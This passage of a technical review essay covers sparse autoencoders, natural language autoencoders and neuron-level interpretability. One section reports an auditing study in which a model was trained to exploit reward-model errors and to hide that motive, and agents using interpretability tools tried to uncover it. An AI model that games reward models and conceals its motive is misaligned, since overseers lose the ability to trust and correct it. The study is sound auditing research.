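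Description length also falls if the sender stops transmitting the strength of each active atom. With 7-bit coefficients and 14.6-bit labels, this saves about a third of the bits. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries in which every atom is either on or off, to prevent the exact strengths from carrying uninterpretable information. Most of their tests used skip-transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input.

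The binary dictionaries had better ratings when averaged over atoms, but ordinary dictionaries did slightly better when Quirke and colleagues weighted each atom by how often it is active. The binary dictionary had some atoms that were active on more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could not interpret them. No atom in the ordinary dictionary was active on more than 10% of tokens. They suspect that information had moved from the activation strengths into these frequently active atoms. The binary dictionaries also reconstructed less accurately, so the two kinds were not compared at equal error. Even so, the weighted average is the better guide for someone reading codes, who sees an atom more often the more often it is active.

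For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares atoms with human-labelled concepts. It also tests whether the matching atoms respond correctly when one attribute of an image changes. Very wide dictionaries could do worse on this test, and moderate sizes gave the best balance between covering the concepts and responding selectively. This resembles the result for handwritten digits, where a dictionary of medium width gave the shortest description. But medium widths could have done best here for other reasons, and the comparison doesn't measure description length in bits.

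The other comparisons in this group rely on L0, dominance or frequency, so they test description length only indirectly. The SAEBench dictionaries are public, so a researcher could test it directly by computing the entropies of their rounded codes, selecting SAEs with equal error, and checking whether the number of bits predicts the frequency-weighted ratings better than L0 does. If it does, that would support using bits as a proxy. Without such a result, the evidence for the proxy is limited to the handwritten digits and a few worked examples.

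### Equal length, different information

People need a description to be readable and to keep the information they want to use. Deshpande proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that two codes with the same L0 and the same error can lose different information. The proof concerns linear readouts, which are formulas fitted to predict some property from an activation.

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) using the same dictionary, which has one atom for each axis. The first reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the second as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one atom per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. Their codes also take the same number of bits, because they contain the same values with the atoms swapped. If a researcher fits a readout for each axis using ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the two SAEs give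 different results. With a suitable penalty, the readout for the first axis predicts 0.50 from the original activations and 0.69 from the first SAE's reconstructions, while the readout for the second axis is unaffected. The second SAE changes only the readout for the second axis, by the same amount. Description length therefore gives no reason to prefer either SAE, though someone interested in only one of the axes should prefer one.

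Deshpande proposes adding a term to the training loss that compares readouts fitted to the original activations with readouts fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 atoms and about 31 active per token, this reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% without raising the squared error. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved, but almost a tenth got clearly worse.

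The gain did not extend to every use. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original model's than with the standard SAE. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In a test on Pythia-160M, small groups of atoms were also slightly worse at identifying labelled concepts.

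The researcher can instead specify which readouts matter. On artificial data, this reduced distortion in the chosen family of readouts by about 25%, with no observed loss in reconstruction. What to preserve depends on the researcher's purpose. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, the researcher makes this choice by setting the error tolerance before counting bits. Deshpande did not measure description length but suggests that future work do so, counting the atoms' identities, their strengths and the dictionary.

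### Activations in ordinary words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) compress activations without a sparse dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from these paragraphs alone.

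Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many text snippets, listing what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately. The reconstructor keeps training too, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

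The reconstruction reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. This result is perhaps the clearest experimental counterpart to the case of the text and the network. A token limit and low error were not enough to make the descriptions usable, and the readable form had to come from the summaries.

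The finished descriptions could still contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. The shuffling result also suggests that the order of the points matters little, although the reconstructor is a nonlinear network and doesn't simply add them up.

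These descriptions are long in bits. At GPT-2's 15.6 bits per token, 500 tokens take up to 7,800 bits, more than five times as many as the GPT-2 SAE's code. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and ordinary prose is easy to compress. But the decoder is also much larger, since it is most of a language model instead of a single matrix. Readers can understand the longer description without looking up dozens of atoms in a catalogue.

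Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how useful this is in an auditing exercise. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had created the motive. Agents without NLAs succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE atoms revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

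The success may not come entirely from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents describing the reward models' errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that an activation doesn't encode. A linear decoder is much less able to do this. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

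NLA descriptions also include invented details. One description, for a poem about a rabbit, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input. Another, for a text about Korean history, named a historical source that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more often correct than those about particulars, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises people to read the descriptions for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods. Claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check than claims about the input, which can easily be compared with the text.

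The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved and the descriptions became more informative on most tests. One might have expected training to eliminate false claims gradually, because removing a true claim usually damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one.

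## Does the sparse structure come from the network or from the method?

An SAE produces sparse codes for whatever activations it is trained on, because its training penalises or rules out dense codes. If sparsity is a property of trained networks, an SAE trained on their activations should achieve something that controls don't. A control can replace the trained network with an untrained one, or keep the network and limit what the SAE can learn.

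### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. The third was the model as it was before training. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

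Most of the SAEs were TopK designs with 32 active atoms and 64 times as many atoms as the activation has entries. Heap and colleagues rated 100 atoms from each SAE with the usual automated procedure. On the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained network and the untrained versions overlapped, and the scores for the negative control were near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and untrained networks in many settings.

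Good ratings therefore don't show that an atom matches something the network learned. But Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each atom's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later atoms stand for more abstract things. In models with random weights it tended to stay low, and many atoms responded to only one token or a few. Such atoms, for example one that responds only to the word "the", are easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained.

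Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that ratings could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for untrained versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that chess differs from language because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in games.

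On this account, language is already sparse before any network processes it. A random network might preserve that sparsity or add some of its own. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that both are plausible, but did not decide between them. Either answer would change the contingent view without refuting it. Sparsity would still be a fact about the activations, but it would come from the text or the architecture, so finding it in a trained network would reveal little about the effects of training.

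### Dictionaries that can hardly learn

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the atoms stay at random directions and training adjusts only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's directions stay random and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each atom switches on. In the soft-frozen baseline, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

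The main tests used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 (2B), with 73,728 atoms and 500 million tokens of training text. The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated ratings of atoms | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

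In their survey, Shi and colleagues treat this result as a reason for caution, because a dictionary can score well even when its directions have barely moved from where they started. They add that the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well, and that showing the network uses it requires changing the feature and measuring the effect.

However, the soft-frozen atoms are less random than they sound. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, so it can still learn a lot. All three baselines also train at least half of the SAE on activations from a trained network. They show that the usual scores depend little on the exact directions, but they can't show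 whether those activations have sparse structure.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each feature active 0.625% of the time, so about 20 were active at once. All the SAEs had the right number of atoms and the right L0, but three of the four designs found almost none of the features, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

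When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of all features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all from the most common ones. This roughly matches the prediction of Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, and they also used TopK SAEs.

### The missing measurement in bits

Neither study measures description length. Heap and colleagues compute an entropy, but it measures how an atom's activation is spread over tokens, not how many bits a code takes.

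A new calculation suggests that counting bits would have exposed the failure on the artificial data. Numbering the possible sets of 20 active atoms out of 3,200 takes about 172 bits, before the sender transmits any coefficients. The features point in random directions, so the variance is nearly even, and a dense Gaussian code with the same 33% error takes

100 × ½ log₂(1/0.33) ≈ 80 bits.

The failed SAEs' codes are more than twice as long as a code that assumes no sparse structure at all. The true features do much better. With 7 bits for each coefficient they take 312 bits and describe the data almost exactly, while a dense code of that length leaves an error of about 1.3%. (An SAE with the right dictionary might still miss this code, because its one-step encoder picks up interference from the other 19 active atoms.)

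A rougher version of the same calculation is possible for Gemma. Suppose both SAEs in the table have 160 active atoms, one of the levels that Korznikov and colleagues tested. If each SAE's code identifies the set of active atoms by number and uses 7 bits per coefficient, it takes about 2,760 bits. If the variance is the same in every direction, a dense code takes about 3,150 bits at the trained SAE's 15% error and 2,590 at the baseline's 21%. The trained SAE's code is then 12% shorter than the dense code with the same error, and the baseline's is 6% longer. So the difference between the two SAEs, though barely visible in the ratings, could determine whether the dictionary compresses anything. However, real variance is uneven, which reduces the length of both dense codes, possibly enough to make them shorter than both SAE codes.

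A proper experiment would run the same text through a trained network and a copy with randomised weights, and record the activations at one layer of each. The researcher would create a third set by rotating the trained network's activations to their principal directions and shuffling the values along each direction separately. This preserves the variances, and therefore the length of the dense Gaussian code, but destroys the combinations of values that occur together. Shuffling only the order of the tokens would change nothing, because an SAE describes each activation on its own.

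For each set, she would train SAEs of several widths and sparsity levels, keep those that leave the same share of the variance unexplained, and count the bits for the rounded codes and the dictionary. She would then compare the total with the length of the dense Gaussian code for the same set. She would have to set the tolerance in squared error because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a randomised network predicts text so badly that its prediction loss can't be used to judge the SAE.

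If the sparse code takes fewer bits than the dense code only for the trained network's activations, training has produced the sparse structure. If the saving is as large for the randomised network's activations, the structure comes from the text or the architecture. If the saving is similar for the shuffled set, it comes from how values are spread along single directions and doesn't require features that combine several directions.

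The untrained network's activations might even have the shortest description. At a language model's input, an activation is little more than the token's embedding, so a dictionary with one atom per token can describe it with one active atom. An untrained network may keep much of this simplicity in later layers, whereas a trained one mixes in information about context. A short code for the untrained network's activations would then reflect the size of its vocabulary.

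### What the training objective imposes

Some patterns in SAEs follow from the objective alone. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, without assuming anything about how the network produced the activations. He does assume that atoms have length one, that coefficients are never negative, that the dictionary adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction, and that each activation gets the best possible code.

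His main condition is easiest to see with two atoms at an angle θ, each of which is off on some inputs. Let z₂ be the coefficient of atom 2 and μ₂ its average, and define

r₂ = (z₂ − μ₂)/μ₂.

The scaled code r₂ is −1 when atom 2 is off and positive when the atom is stronger than average. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values that r₂ takes while atom 1 is off. With more atoms, the negated cosines between one atom and each of the others form a vector. This vector must lie in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the similarly scaled codes that occur while that atom is off.

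Two independent, rarely active features easily meet the condition. While one is off, the other ranges from absent to far above its average, so every angle is allowed. But if atom 1 stands for "dog" and atom 2 for "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, and r₂ is always −1 in those cases. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate atoms.

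The L1 penalty can cause absorption and feature splitting. Suppose the network stores a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "labrador" direction, each with strength 1. Using one atom for each direction gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single atom that points diagonally between them gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the diagonal atom, and the "dog" atom stays off for labradors, which is called absorption. If every breed gets its own atom and the "dog" atom disappears, the result is called feature splitting.

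Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies, because the objective causes splitting even when the network has them. This result may not hold for TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. In Peng and colleagues' tests with TopK, broad parent atoms stopped disappearing once the limit on active atoms was loose enough.

The objective can also distort the atoms it keeps. If a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom tilts towards the "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. A dense variable can also look sparse. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that the best dictionary uses one atom if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise two atoms pointing in opposite directions. The two atoms divide the data at the median, so neither is active on more than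 half of the inputs, even if the variable matters on all of them. This matches the pairs of opposite atoms that Sun and colleagues found in SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2025, which were active on 10% to 50% of inputs. We therefore can't infer how often the network uses a variable from how often an atom for it is active.

Widening the dictionary adds to these effects. If two atoms together reconstruct an activation, a new atom that points straight from the bias to that activation can reconstruct it with less L1, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With enough atoms, the best dictionary has one atom for each ray (a straight line running outward from the bias) on which activations lie. When reconstruction is nearly exact, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms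 on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four atoms became active, one for each arm.

Real activations would rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so as an SAE gets very wide, its limit is close to the memorising dictionary, with L0 equal to 1. Activations close enough to the bias need no atom, and the penalty sets how close. All of this holds whether or not the network has been trained, so falling L0 and finer atoms in wider SAEs are not by themselves evidence about the network.

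Dorrell also used the condition to test trained SAEs. For an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, he found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active atoms, or about 14 million ordered pairs, on the kind of text it was trained on. He found none on English Wikipedia either. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers, with more violations in layers further from layer 8.

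Many of the violations were new hierarchies. An atom that responded to occasional French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical atom was active. In code, an atom for stray spaces became active on all indentation, while another responded only to nested indentation. (In ordinary text the second atom responded to islands and beaches.)

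Passing the test suggests that an SAE is close to optimal for its training text, but not that its atoms match the network's features, since an optimal dictionary can hide a hierarchy that the network has. The test is easy to run, and failing it is a sign that the dictionary no longer suits the data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and Dorrell tested it only on pairs of atoms and samples of larger sets.

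### One job per neuron

Researchers began training dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are readable. He and his colleagues did a preliminary audit of neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, in the language model Qwen3-32B. They judged that about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

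Cammarata thinks researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When he retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts.

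Cammarata also returned to a neuron that had become a standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. In a related circuit, which he and Chris Olah had presented as superposition, information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. The superposition account requires a later neuron to read that combination back out, and Cammarata now says that none does.

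In his view, most of what looks like arbitrary mixing is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the neuron's final responses would look like a mixture, although each step is understandable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thinks the essay is too loose in what it counts as a neuron with one meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

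The definition matters because anyone can say a neuron detects a single thing by choosing a broad enough label. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against relying on a precise score. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A broad label is more useful if it makes correct predictions, and the V-shape label does, since the neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes inhibit it.

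Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports Nanda's other objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Knowing what each neuron means would then not be enough to understand the plan, and independent additivity would fail for its explanation.

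The improvement over earlier audits is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, but the tools and the standard of judgment have also changed. The 90% figure comes from a different network as well, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a review of the essay, warns that it is not comparable to the 1.7%.

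### What readable neurons would change

If the audits are right, researchers may not need to learn an overcomplete dictionary, at least for the neurons inside a network's layers. They could use the network's own units, so they would not have to choose a width or a penalty, and there would be no dictionary training to cause the distortions that Dorrell describes.

But overcompleteness would remain. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their outputs to a shared activation with only 1,600 entries, so their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons having several meanings, and finding readable neurons doesn't show whether the shared activation contains superposition.

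Even if each neuron responds mainly to one thing, the code need not be sparse or short. Such a neuron could be active on every token, just as a weather report includes a temperature every day.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, gives some evidence on this point. In each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

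Suppose a sender transmits only the remaining 7.8%. Identifying which neurons remain takes about 0.4 bits per neuron on average, and sending each remaining value in 8 bits, including its sign, adds about 0.6. The total is about 1 bit per neuron instead of 8. This saving depends on tolerating some error, because the weak activations are not zero. A dense code allowed the same rise in loss would also need fewer than 8 bits per neuron, and nobody has yet compared the two codes on either a trained or an untrained network.

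Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short verbal descriptions predict what neurons do. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these simulated values for the removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

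Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its function is clear from its output, although the inputs that trigger it have little in common. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret each one, but a description of how the model recalls the fact has to include many of them.
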